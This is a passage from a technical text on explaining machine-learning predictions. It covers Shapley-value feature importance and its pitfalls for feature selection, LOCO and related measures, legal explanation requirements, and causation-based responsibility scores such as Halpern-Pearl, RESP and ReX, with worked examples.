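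The official interpretation of the rules suggested two ways to choose the reasons. A lender could find the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for those who narrowly passed. For a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, these differences are exactly the interventional Shapley values, with the chosen group as the reference distribution. The match is exact only for additive models. When features interact, an applicant has no separate score for each factor, and the lender has to choose how to divide the overall score among the factors.

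So a lender can meet this requirement without telling applicants how to get approved. But Congress hoped the notices would teach people where their credit fell short, and Ustun and colleagues propose adding a flipset to each one. Barocas and colleagues think reasons and advice serve different purposes. Reasons show applicants which factors dominated the decision, including those they can't change, while advice helps them get a better result next time.

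In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in case C-203/22 that this gives them a right to an intelligible explanation of how the system actually used their data to reach the result. Wachter and colleagues had argued in 2017 that the GDPR wording did not amount to a legally binding right to an explanation. In the 2025 case, a mobile phone company had refused a contract to a customer in Austria after an automated credit assessment. The Court said that a complex formula is not enough, but that a court could accept an explanation of how far different personal data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual gives at least one example of such a difference, which a list of SHAP scores need not do.

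## Can features with low Shapley importance be dropped?

The bank's developers may want a cheaper model that asks customers for less information. To choose which features to drop, they need one score per feature for the whole dataset, whereas a SHAP score is about a single prediction. The usual solution is to ignore the signs and take an average:

importance of feature i = average of |φ(i)| over all cases in the data

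The developers then rank the features and discard the lowest, or all those below some cut-off.

*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten recent examples of scientists using the same averages. A study of wastewater treatment used them to choose 4 of 32 features for a closer look, and a study of ageing used them to pick out 20 of 48 biological measurements. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that scientists often mention feature selection but are careful about doing it. Most use the averages to decide which features to analyse further, though that also means deciding which to ignore.

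### Three reasons to drop a feature

A developer may want a smaller model that predicts equally well. An auditor may want to set aside the features that an existing model doesn't use. A scientist may want to know which genes matter for a disease, and use the model only to find out. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) argues that a score that helps people understand a model may not help them understand the world. If several genes carry the same information about a disease, the scientist should consider them equally important, even if the model uses only one.

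*Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) gives two small examples in which whether a feature can be dropped depends on the user's goal. In the first, x1 and x2 are always equal and a model returns their average. The auditor should keep both because the model uses both, but the developer can drop either one. In the second, x affects m, and m alone determines the outcome. The developer can drop x if m is available, but a scientist who dropped it would lose one of the causes.

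### When the averages work

Dropping features with low Shapley importance is safest when the features are independent and the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. A feature's Shapley value is then the value of its function minus that function's average, so a feature with zero importance has a constant function and can be dropped from the model.

Even here, ranking features by their average absolute score can understate those that matter a great deal to a few people. If the model predicts as well as possible, dropping a feature raises the average squared error by the average of its squared scores, not its absolute scores. Suppose one feature adds 10 to the output for one applicant in a hundred, and another raises or lowers the output by 0.3 with equal probability. Their average absolute scores are about 0.2 and 0.3, so the first looks less important. But dropping the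 first adds 0.99 to the average squared error, while dropping the second adds 0.09.

### Copies share the credit

More serious problems arise when features carry the same information. Let A and B be independent features, each equally likely to be 1 or −1, and let the model return A + B. Each has an absolute score of 1 for every input. If a third feature, C, is added as an exact copy of B, then under the conditional value function, whichever of B and C comes second adds no information. B and C split the credit and score 1/2 each, while A still scores 1.

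A developer with a cut-off of 0.75 would keep A and discard both B and C. Since B and C are copies, dropping only one of them would have done no harm, but with both gone the best remaining prediction is A, which is wrong by 1 in every case.

Kumar and colleagues work out the general case. Here a₀ is A's marginal contribution when nothing else is known, a₁ is its contribution once B is known, and b₀ and b₁ are the same quantities for B.

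| Feature | Score without C | Score with C |
|---|---|---|
| A | a₀/2 + a₁/2 | a₀/3 + 2a₁/3 |
| B | b₀/2 + b₁/2 | b₀/3 + b₁/6 |
| C | – | b₀/3 + b₁/6 |

If all four contributions are 1, the table gives the scores above. If A and B overlap, adding C also changes A's score. Suppose A and B each contribute 1 alone but only 0.2 once the other is known. Adding C then lowers A's score from 0.6 to 0.47 and raises the combined score of B and its copy, C, from 0.6 to 0.73. Kumar and colleagues point out that if B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking one that always matches it, two auditors can reach different results about effectively the same model, depending on whether they count C as a feature.

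With the interventional value function, the scores depend on how the model uses the copies. If the model returns A + B and ignores C, B keeps its score of 1. If it returns A + B/2 + C/2, which gives the same prediction for every real case, B and C again score 1/2 each.

Dropping one feature at a time and recalculating the scores avoids this mistake, because B's score returns to 1 once C is dropped. But it doesn't always work, as a second kind of example shows.

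### Axioms that work against selection

Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen (2021) use toy games in *Shapley Values for Feature Selection* to argue that the Shapley axioms can work against the goals of feature selection. Symmetry gives two copies of a feature the same score, and efficiency makes them share a fixed total. These rules are reasonable for dividing a payment, but a developer selecting features wants to keep one copy and drop the other.

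One of their games is about sharing a taxi. Suppose three passengers live along the same road, and the fares to their homes are 3, 7 and 10. Any group pays the fare to its most distant home. All three passengers split the first 3 units equally, the two who live further away split the next 4, and the one who lives furthest away pays the last 3 alone, so the Shapley values are 1, 3 and 6.

Features can behave in the same way when the payoff is the amount of an outcome's variance that a group of features explains. Raskutti and colleagues describe a chain in which x2 is x1 plus noise, x3 is x2 plus more noise, and the outcome is x3 plus further noise. If x1 has a variance of 3 and the noise added to form x2 and x3 has variances of 4 and 3, then x1 explains 3 units of the outcome's variance, x2 explains 7 and x3 explains 10. Adding x1 or x2 to x3 explains nothing more. The developer needs only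 x3, yet x1 and x2 together receive 40% of the credit.

Three independent features that explained 1, 3 and 6 units separately would get the same scores. Dropping the first two would then lose 4 units instead of none, and no cut-off on the scores could distinguish the two cases. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) similarly objects that Shapley values can give importance to irrelevant features, and concludes that this undermines their use for both selection and scientific discovery. The chain supports the conclusion about selection better than the one about discovery. If each feature in the chain causes the next, x1 does affect the outcome, and a scientist would want to know that.

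The opposite error, dropping a useful feature, is also possible. In another of Fryer and colleagues' examples, about the holder of a secret, x1, x2 and x3 have Shapley values of 2, 4 and 4. These values arise if, for instance, x2 and x3 are copies that explain 7 units, and x1 explains nothing alone but adds 3 to either copy. Keeping the two highest-scoring features then explains 7 units, while keeping x1 and one copy explains all 10. Removing the lowest-scoring feature and recalculating doesn't help, because x1 is removed first.

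### A score of zero for every real case

The features discarded so far had low but nonzero scores. A feature might seem safe to drop if its importance is exactly zero. A zero for one case can come from positive and negative contributions that cancel, but they seem unlikely to cancel for every case in the data.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a feature can score zero on all the data and still affect the model's output, so a feature with a low score is not necessarily safe to drop. In their main example, all the data lie on a ring in the plane. The output clearly varies with both features around the ring, but the first feature's interventional score is zero at every point on it. To calculate the scores, SHAP also runs the model on points off the ring, where no data exist. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose outputs there that make the first feature's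 scores zero.

A model with only six possible inputs can do the same. It returns x1 when x2 = 0 and −3 times x1 when x2 = 1. Only the first three inputs in the table ever occur.

| x1 | x2 | Share of cases | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 0 | 1/4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
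| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The output equals x1 in every real case, yet x1 has an importance of zero and x2 has an importance of 1/2. For the input (1, 0), adding x1 second raises the expected output from 0 to 1. Adding it first lowers the expected output from 0 to −1, because half of the reference inputs have x2 = 1 and the model returns −3 for the combination (1, 1), which never occurs. These two changes average to zero. A developer who trusted the scores would drop x1 and keep x2, even though x2 can't distinguish an output of 1 from an output of −1.

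The conditional value function avoids impossible inputs and correctly gives x1 all the credit here, but it still has the problem with copies.

### Shuffling the columns

x1 has nonzero scores in the last three rows of the table, which suggests a remedy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues define the extended support as all combinations of individually possible feature values, including combinations that never occur. They prove that a feature's interventional score is zero everywhere on the extended support if and only if the model doesn't depend on that feature there, so a feature that scores zero throughout the extended support can be dropped safely.

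One can sample from the extended support by shuffling each column of the data table separately, without changing the model. The shuffled rows serve as both the inputs to explain and the reference inputs, and one averages the absolute scores as before. In the six-input example, shuffling makes all six inputs possible and raises the importance of x1 from 0 to 1/2, the same as that of x2.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove a result for importances that are small but not zero. Suppose the model has d features and its output is always between 0 and 1. If a feature's importance on the shuffled distribution is at most ε, some function g that doesn't use the feature satisfies:

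average of (f(x) − g(x))² < d² × ε

A similar bound, with an extra term for sampling error, holds for Kernel SHAP's estimates. The bound holds even if those estimates aren't close to the true Shapley values, which is useful because nobody had proved how close they are.

But the bound is loose. A function that always returns 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2, so its average squared error is at most 1/4 without using any features. With ten features, the bound improves on this only if the importance is below 0.0025. With the 48 measurements in the ageing study, the importance would have to be below about 0.0001. The bound also covers only the average error over the shuffled data, so the error on real cases could be larger if they make up a small part of the extended support.

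The guarantee is useful to an auditor who wants to know which features the model ignores. It is less useful to the developer, because it doesn't identify redundant features that the model uses. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that there are better methods than SHAP for eliminating features, and they offer the shuffle as a correction for people who already use SHAP this way.

### What a zero means for each method

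Raskutti and colleagues extend the question to other measures of importance by asking which kinds of irrelevance a score of zero establishes. They call each kind a "null". A feature might be unrelated to the outcome, add no information beyond the other features, leave the best achievable prediction error unchanged, have no effect on the model's output, or have no causal effect on the outcome.

The table shows their approach applied to several measures. Mutual information measures statistical dependence and detects relationships of any shape. Leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) measures how much prediction error rises when one refits the model without a feature. SAGE calculates Shapley values for predictive accuracy instead of the model's output. MinShap replaces SAGE's average with a feature's smallest marginal contribution.

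| Measure | Sense of "irrelevant" | Do all irrelevant features score zero? | Does zero prove irrelevance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the outcome | Unrelated to the outcome | Yes | No |
| Mutual information with the outcome | Unrelated to the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Interventional Shapley value | No effect on the model's output | Yes | No |
| SAGE | No effect on the best prediction error | No | Not in general |
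| LOCO | No effect on the best prediction error | Yes | Yes |
| MinShap | No effect on the best prediction error | Yes | Only under a condition |

These answers assume unlimited data. Correlation fails the last test because it detects only straight-line relationships. If the outcome is x² and x is equally likely to be positive or negative, the correlation is zero. SAGE fails the first test in the chain because it gives x1 credit for what x1 would add if x2 and x3 were missing. MinShap gives x1 zero there because x1 adds nothing once x3 is known.

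MinShap requires that a feature that adds nothing to some group of features also adds nothing to any larger group. Interactions break this rule. If the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two 0/1 features is 1, neither feature helps alone, so MinShap gives both a score of zero, although together they determine the outcome.

Raskutti and colleagues then compared these and other measures on ten kinds of synthetic data, each with 18 features. In most of them, six features had a designed relationship to the outcome and to one another, and the other twelve were noise. SAGE did worse than every other method on chains because it gave importance to the intermediate features. MinShap avoided that error but scored every feature zero when only interactions mattered and when each useful feature had a close substitute. LOCO gave features in redundant pairs so little importance that sampling error made the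 useful ones hard to tell from noise.

Raskutti and colleagues don't rank the methods, because the right answer depends on what "irrelevant" means. In the chain, for instance, the intermediate features are irrelevant to the best prediction but still cause the outcome. A benchmark that counted credit for them as an error would be fair for a developer who wants good predictions, but not for a scientist who wants to find causes.

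### The largest contribution

Catav and colleagues designed a score for the scientist. They wanted a feature's importance to be at least what it adds to all the others, and never to fall when someone measures more features. The smallest score that meets both requirements is the feature's largest marginal contribution to any group of features. They call this score marginal contribution feature importance (MCI).

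Their example has three independent 0/1 features, and the outcome is 1 if x1 = 1 and at least one of x2 and x3 is 1. The payoff of a group of features is its mutual information with the outcome, in bits. They then add three copies of x1, as might happen if a scientist suspects one biological mechanism and measures several proteins that respond to it.

| Feature | Shapley value | With three extra copies of x1 | MCI, with or without the copies |
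|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| x2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| x3 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The Shapley value of x1 drops below those of x2 and x3, so the scientist's thoroughness makes the suspected mechanism look less important. MCI doesn't change, because a copy can't raise or lower the largest contribution a feature makes to any group. This makes MCI a poor tool for shrinking a model, since every copy has the same score as the original and passes the same cut-offs.

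MCI may also credit features that are unrelated to the outcome. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) objects that a feature can earn a high score just by removing noise from another. Suppose a sensor reports a patient's temperature plus an error, and a second feature records the error. Subtracting the error from the reading gives the exact temperature. A developer should keep the error because it is useful for prediction, but a scientist can't learn anything from it about what causes fever.

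### Leaving features out

For a developer, the most direct measure is LOCO, because it calculates the cost of dropping a feature:

LOCO(i) = prediction error without feature i − prediction error with all features

In *Feature Importance*, Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023) compare Shapley values for predictive accuracy with LOCO, the increase in error when a feature is dropped and the model is retrained. A Shapley value is a weighted average of LOCO over all the smaller models one could build from the features. Verdinelli and Wasserman question why a feature's contribution to these models should matter, since most of them predict badly. They also object that the average has no clear meaning, whereas LOCO is the increase in error that the developer would see.

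LOCO also takes less computation, because it requires refitting the model once per feature, while an accurate Shapley estimate may require thousands of refits when the dataset is large. They conclude that Shapley values offer little that LOCO doesn't.

Copied features are the main difficulty for this conclusion. When the model uses A, B and C, dropping either B or C alone loses nothing because its copy remains. Both therefore have a LOCO of zero, and a developer who discarded every feature with a zero would wrongly drop both, as would one who used a Shapley cut-off of 0.75. The Shapley values of 1/2 at least show that B and C contain something useful. Verdinelli and Wasserman accept that averaging over smaller models sometimes reduces this distortion, but with d identical copies each gets only 1/d of the total, which is close to zero when d is large.

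"Feature Importance: A Closer Look at Shapley Values and LOCO" recommends a normalised version of LOCO. Ordinary LOCO is the increase in a model's mean squared error when it is retrained without a feature. The normalised version divides this by the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't predict. In a linear model, this gives the square of the feature's coefficient, however strong the correlations are. Suppose an outcome is 5x plus noise, x has a variance of 1, and another feature has a correlation of 0.99 with x. Ordinary LOCO for x is about 0.5, because the other feature is nearly as good a predictor, but normalised LOCO is 25. A developer deciding whether to drop x needs ordinary LOCO, because it measures how much the error would rise. Normalised LOCO is better for someone who wants to know how strongly the outcome depends on x with the other feature held fixed. If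 the two features are exact copies, normalised LOCO is undefined (zero divided by zero), and the data can't show which copy matters.

The developer can avoid the problem of copies by calculating LOCO for a group of features. Dropping B and C together raises the average squared error by 1, although dropping either one alone doesn't raise it. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest starting with one feature, adding the feature most correlated with it, and recalculating LOCO as the group grows. In a simulation with three features whose pairwise correlations were 0.95, LOCO rose as more of them were added to the group.

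The bank's developers don't need to test every possible group of features, which would take as many refits as an exact Shapley calculation. They also can't rely on correlations to find every substitute, because a feature that is the product of two others may be uncorrelated with both. However they choose the features to drop, they can refit the model without all of them at once and compare its errors with the original's on customers whose data wasn't used to train either model.

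## Do causation and responsibility give a better answer?

A court that asks whether an applicant's age caused a refusal is asking about the cause of one particular event. Philosophers call this actual causation, to distinguish it from general causal claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". Several research groups have used theories of actual causation to explain individual predictions, and offer these explanations as alternatives to SHAP.

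### Why "but for" is not enough

The standard legal test is that A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. This test fails when either of two causes would have been enough on its own. Suppose lightning strikes a dry forest just as an arsonist drops a lit match, and either alone would have burned the forest down. Removing just one of them would not have prevented the fire, so by this test neither caused it. The "1 OR 1" example has the same structure.

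*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) also discusses a harder case. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim was just as good, so the bottle would have shattered without Suzy's throw. Most people would still say that Suzy's throw, not Billy's, caused the bottle to shatter.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition that handles both cases. It describes a situation with variables, such as whether Suzy throws, and equations that determine some variables from others. In the 2015 version, the actual values of a set of variables X are a cause of an outcome if three conditions hold:

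1. X had those values, and the outcome occurred.
2. The outcome would not have occurred if X had had certain other values while some set W of other variables kept their actual values. W can be empty.
3. No smaller set within X meets the second condition.

If X is a single variable and W is empty, this is the but-for test.

For the bottle, we need variables for whose rock hits it as well as for who throws. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and suppose that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle stays whole, so Suzy's throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle shatters without it whichever facts we hold fixed. To prevent the forest fire, we have to remove both the lightning and the match, so the two together are the cause, and each is part of it.

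Halpern and Pearl's earlier versions, from 2001 and 2005, also let us change the other variables. The lightning is then a cause by itself, because if we suppose that nobody dropped a match, the fire depends on the lightning. To avoid counting too many things as causes, both versions require that the outcome still occur if we make the other changes but leave the supposed cause alone. The 2005 version also requires this if we make only some of the other changes.

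### Degrees of responsibility

These definitions say only whether something is a cause. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a score. The degree of responsibility of a factor for an outcome is:

1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other variables we have to change before the outcome depends on the factor. A factor that isn't a cause gets 0.

Their main example is an election with 11 voters. If the winner gets all 11 votes, changing one vote doesn't change the outcome. A voter's vote becomes critical only after five others switch, making the result 6–5. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the result is already 6–5, each of the six majority voters is critical and has a degree of responsibility of 1.

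To calculate Shapley values for the same election, we can treat it as a model that outputs 1 if most voters say "yes", and use a reference input in which everyone says "no". At 11–0, the voters are interchangeable, so each gets an equal share of the change in output, 1/11. At 6–5, the five "no" voters match the reference and get 0. The other six produce a majority only when all of them have switched from "no" to "yes", so each gets 1/6. The table shows the scores of a voter on the winning side, including two further results.

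| Result | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/6 | 1/11 |
| 6–5 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 1–0 | 1 | 1 |
| 100–99 | 1 | 1/100 |

The degree of responsibility measures how close a factor is to being critical, while the Shapley value divides a fixed total among the factors. In a 6–5 vote, the voters' degrees of responsibility add up to 6, and in an 11–0 vote they add up to 11/6. These sums have no meaning, because one voter can be critical without reducing another's responsibility.

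Chockler and Halpern saw the last two rows as a weakness of their score, because someone who cast one of 100 winning votes might reasonably feel less responsible than someone who cast the only vote. They suggested that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the score. They also reported that Halpern was working on another definition, based on the Shapley value, to distinguish the two cases by how widely a group shares responsibility.

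Neither score determines what a court should do. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks had hit a $100 bottle at the same moment, Suzy and Billy would each have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. But Chockler and Halpern note that under the American doctrine of joint and several liability, the owner could recover the full $100 from Suzy if Billy had no money. However, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) cites research in which the degree of responsibility broadly matched how people allocate responsibility.

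### Responsibility for a prediction

The 2015 definition becomes much simpler when the only variables are a model's features and its output, and no feature affects another, because features left alone keep their actual values. A cause of the prediction is then a minimal set of features that can change it, which is a CXp. A feature's degree of responsibility is 1 divided by the size of the smallest CXp that contains it. Since the relevant features are exactly those that appear in some CXp, this score is zero for every irrelevant feature and positive for every relevant one. It therefore satisfies the rule that SHAP's critics insist on, without using Shapley's formula.

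If we ask why the two-feature model's output at (1, 1) is exactly 1, the only CXp is {x1}, so x1's degree of responsibility is 1 and x2's is 0. If we ask why the output is at least 1, both features must change to bring it below 1, so the only CXp is {x1, x2} and each feature's degree is 1/2.

### RESP

A score that depends only on the number of changes treats common and rare changes alike. *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes* (Bertossi, Li and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that refuses Alice a loan. Among millions of past customers, a clerk finds one who got the loan and differs from Alice only in being born in Luxembourg. Birthplace passes the but-for test, but it explains the refusal poorly, because almost everyone else who differs from Alice only in birthplace was also refused.

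Their score, RESP, therefore starts with an average. Let L be 1 for the decision we want to explain and 0 for the alternative, and let a be the input:

COUNTER(i) = L(a) − average of L when feature i is redrawn at random and the rest stay fixed

If this is above zero, it is the feature's RESP score. If it is zero, RESP changes as few other features as possible, without changing the decision, until redrawing feature i can make a difference. The score is the resulting average difference divided by one more than the number of other features changed. If several sets of changed values would work, RESP uses the set that gives the highest score. This leaves part of the Luxembourg problem unsolved, because RESP allows changes to the other features however unlikely they are.

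Bertossi and colleagues prove that a feature's COUNTER score divided by n, the number of features, is one part of its SHAP score under the conditional value function. This is because the feature comes last in one of every n orders, and its contribution in those orders is its COUNTER score. The rest of the SHAP score comes from orders in which other features are still unknown.

They compared the scores on credit data from the company FICO, using a model with 23 features that rated 1,020 test applicants as bad risks. They used an explanation read directly from the model's weights as the standard. RESP came close to it, and both most often ranked the time since the last credit inquiry first. The two disagreed about an outside agency's risk estimate, which was RESP's second most frequent top feature but never came first in the explanation from the weights. For one applicant, raising this estimate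 from 61 to 81 would have reversed the decision, but changing either of the top two features in the explanation from the weights could not have done so alone.

This example supports RESP as an answer to "what would have reversed the decision?". But the experiment is a poor test of RESP against SHAP, because the two scores used different distributions. RESP drew each feature independently, while SHAP used only the combinations of feature values in the data. Bertossi and colleagues had little choice, because exact SHAP scores are intractable for independent features, even with some simple classifiers, and RESP rarely gives a nonzero score on the raw data. It needs past customers who differ from one another in only one feature. With 30 features of ten values each and 10,000 past customers, a randomly chosen applicant has at most about a 1 in 5,000 chance of getting a nonzero score, even if we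 allow changes to eight other features.

### ReX

An image classifier might have tens of thousands of pixels as its features. *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) describes ReX, a tool that looks for a small set of pixels that is enough to get the same label when ReX masks all the others, for example by turning them black.

ReX divides the image into four random rectangles and runs the classifier with each combination of them masked. Rectangles that preserve the label, alone or together, receive responsibility, and ReX divides them further until the pieces are very small. It repeats this from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results to rank the pixels. Finally, it adds pixels to a masked image in order of rank until the classifier gives the original label again.

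Responsibility here differs from Chockler and Halpern's. *You Only Explain Once* (2023) gives 1 to a part that is sufficient alone and 1/5 to each part of a smallest sufficient group of five. In a 6–5 election, this rule would give each majority voter 1/6 rather than 1, because all six are needed to produce the result starting from no votes. The method still uses actual causation, but it explains a different event. ReX starts from a fully masked image and looks for the pixels whose absence causes the label to be missing. The paper is not consistent about this. Its worked example gives 1/2 to each of two parts that are both needed, while its printed algorithm counts masked parts, as Chockler and Halpern's formula would, and gives each of the two parts 1.

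Chockler and colleagues compared ReX with other tools by measuring how much of the image was needed to restore the label, using each tool's ranking of the pixels. The table gives the average percentage for three classifiers on photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. Grad-CAM uses a network's internal layers, and GradientSHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients.

| Tool | ResNet50 | ViT | ConvNeXt |
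|---|---|---|---|
| ReX | 3.3 | 16.9 | 2.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 4.9 | 62.8 | 3.4 |
| LIME | 6.5 | 22.5 | 4.9 |
| GradientSHAP | 28.6 | 38.7 | 13.9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 66.9 | 54.8 | 43.6 |

ReX did best with every classifier, and took about six seconds per image. But the test measures exactly what ReX is designed to achieve, and it uses ReX's own last step to score the other tools. On a different measure, how quickly the classifier's confidence rises as pixels are added in ranked order, LIME beat ReX with ViT. Kernel SHAP did so badly that poor estimation is probably part of the reason. Chockler and colleagues ran every tool with its default settings, and scoring so many pixels accurately would take an enormous number of runs.

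Masking has the same weakness as the interventional value function. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake acknowledge in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) that almost every masked image ReX creates is unlike the classifier's training data. *3D ReX* (2025), which adapts the tool to brain scans, adds that it is debatable which ways of hiding part of an image are meaningful. Researchers still use the tool in medicine, and *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses its output as the starting point for altered images.

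### Responsibility from abductive explanations

*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea of sufficiency to tabular data. Its responsibility index for a feature is 1 divided by the size of the smallest AXp that contains the feature. In its example, a bank approves anyone who is over 20 and wants the loan for education, anyone with a credit score above 700, and anyone with more than $50,000 in the bank. For an applicant who meets all three criteria, the AXps are {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {balance}.

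The table compares the index with Chockler and Halpern's degree and with two voting-power measures that Biradar and colleagues also propose. The Holler-Packel index counts a feature's AXps, and the Deegan-Packel index gives smaller AXps more weight.

| Score | Age | Purpose | Credit score | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Deegan-Packel index | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
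| Holler-Packel index | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Degree of responsibility | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The degree of responsibility is the same for all four features because this applicant would be refused only if three of them changed: the credit score, the balance, and either age or purpose. The responsibility index has the same origin but measures something different. It distinguishes between the features because a high credit score is enough for approval on its own, while age is enough only in combination with purpose.

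Biradar and colleagues prove that each of their indices is the only one to satisfy its own list of axioms. All three lists require that features be treated symmetrically and that a feature in no AXp score zero. The list for the responsibility index also requires, among other things, that a feature score at least as high as another if its smallest AXp is smaller than the other's. The lists for the other two indices instead require that a feature's score never fall when it gains AXps, and they differ in what the scores must add up to.

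They also prove that no index with this second kind of monotonicity can be symmetric, give zero to features in no AXp and have scores that always add up to 1. For example, if {x1} is the only AXp, x1 must score 1. If {x2} becomes an AXp too, x1 still belongs to the same AXps, so it must keep its score of 1. By symmetry, x2 must also score 1, which makes the total 2. The corrected Shapley values that Létoffé and colleagues propose always add up to 1, so x1's score falls to 1/2 when {x2} is also an AXp. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the scores are meant to show what each feature can do or to divide the credit among features.

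Biradar and colleagues tested classifiers that other researchers had designed to fool SHAP. Such a classifier uses a sensitive feature, such as race, when an input looks realistic and harmless features when it doesn't. SHAP runs the model on many unrealistic inputs, so its scores can hide the bias. On data about criminal defendants in Florida, SHAP ranked race first for 41.6% of people, the responsibility index for 94.6%, and the other two indices for 86.7%. On German credit data, where the classifier used gender, SHAP never ranked gender first, while the responsibility index did so for 93% of people.

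The advantage is real, but the responsibility index allowed ties and ranked each of two harmless features first for about 61% of the defendants. An auditor would therefore often have seen race tied with a feature that had played no part in the decision. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices ranked each harmless feature first for only about 15% of the defendants.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

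Pearl's theory of causality offers another way to grade causes, by the probability that a factor was necessary or sufficient. In 2021, Sainyam Galhotra, Romila Pradhan and Babak Salimi built a system called LEWIS on this idea. The necessity of a value is the probability that people who have it and got the outcome would not have got it with a different value. Its sufficiency is the probability that people who have that other value and did not get the outcome would have got it with the value in question. LEWIS estimates both probabilities from past data and a diagram of which features affect which. Mothilal and colleagues' measures instead depend on how often a search program succeeds.

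LENS, which David Watson and three colleagues proposed in the same year, reports sets of conditions instead of scoring single features. The user chooses a distribution of inputs and a threshold, say 90%, and LENS looks for minimal sets of conditions that produce the outcome with at least that probability. If the threshold is 100% and every input is possible, a minimal set of feature values that meets the threshold is an AXp. A lower threshold gives shorter explanations, but sometimes the conditions hold and the outcome doesn't occur.

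The next table gives this section's scores for the two-feature model at (1, 1), with all four inputs equally likely. The SHAP scores are for a model that outputs 1 if the answer to the question is yes and 0 if it is no.

| Score | Exactly 1: x1 | Exactly 1: x2 | At least 1: x1 | At least 1: x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| LEWIS necessity | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
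| Responsibility index | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| LEWIS sufficiency | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| RESP | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| SHAP | 1/2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 |

Every score ranks x1 first for "exactly 1" and ties the features for "at least 1". The numbers differ because some scores measure necessity, some measure sufficiency, and RESP and SHAP average over values the features might have had. The first two rows agree by coincidence. The degree of 1/2 means one other change is needed, while the necessity of 1/2 means the outcome depends on x1 for half of the people who have x1 = 1 and an output of at least 1. If LEWIS considered only people at (1, 1), both features would have a necessity of 0, and the problem with the but-for test would return.

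### Rival definitions, rival causes

A court would want a settled definition of a cause, but the versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition give different results even for simple models. Halpern discusses a lamp with three switches, each of which can be at −1, 0 or 1. The lamp is on if at least two switches match. Switch A is at 1, and B and C are both at −1. Intuitively, A has nothing to do with the lamp being on, and it is also irrelevant in the logical sense. But under the 2005 definition, A's position is a cause. If B were at 1, the lamp would be on because A and B match, and moving A to 0 would turn it off. This requires one change besides A's, so A's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The 2015 definition rules out the change to B, so A's degree of responsibility is zero. If all positions are equally likely, A has a SHAP score of about −0.04, and B and C have scores of 0.13 each. Someone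 who gives up SHAP because it credits irrelevant features therefore has to choose carefully which theory of causation to use instead.

The choice of variables matters as much as the choice of definition. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) describes an "Old Boys' Club Bank" that checks the credit scores of men and rejects everyone else without a check. It rejects Alice, a woman with bad credit. A man with her credit score would have failed the check, and a woman with good credit would have been rejected anyway, so neither her gender nor her credit passes the but-for test. SHAP divides the responsibility about evenly between them. Actual causation can do better if the model has a variable for failing a credit check. Alice never failed one, and if we hold that fixed and suppose she were a man, she would get the loan,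 so the cause is her gender, not her credit.

But a second bank could check credit first and reject women only if they pass. It would make exactly the same decisions as the first, yet by the same reasoning Alice's credit would now be the cause. An explanation based only on inputs and outputs would be the same for both banks. To get a loan from either, Alice would need both her gender and her credit to be different, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, which is as even a division as SHAP's. Actual causation is better than SHAP here only when someone knows the steps that led to the decision. That is realistic for a bank's written procedure, but a neural network may have no step that corresponds to "checked the credit score".

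### Unlikely changes and hard computations

The degree of responsibility depends on how many changes are needed, not on how likely they are. Urbaniak and colleagues illustrate the problem with a person who drops a lit match near a petrol station. In one version, the match falls beside a pump. In the other, it falls far away but sets fire to the tail of a passing squirrel, which runs to the station and starts the fire. Under an all-or-nothing definition, dropping the match is a cause in both versions, although most people would hold the person less responsible for the second fire.

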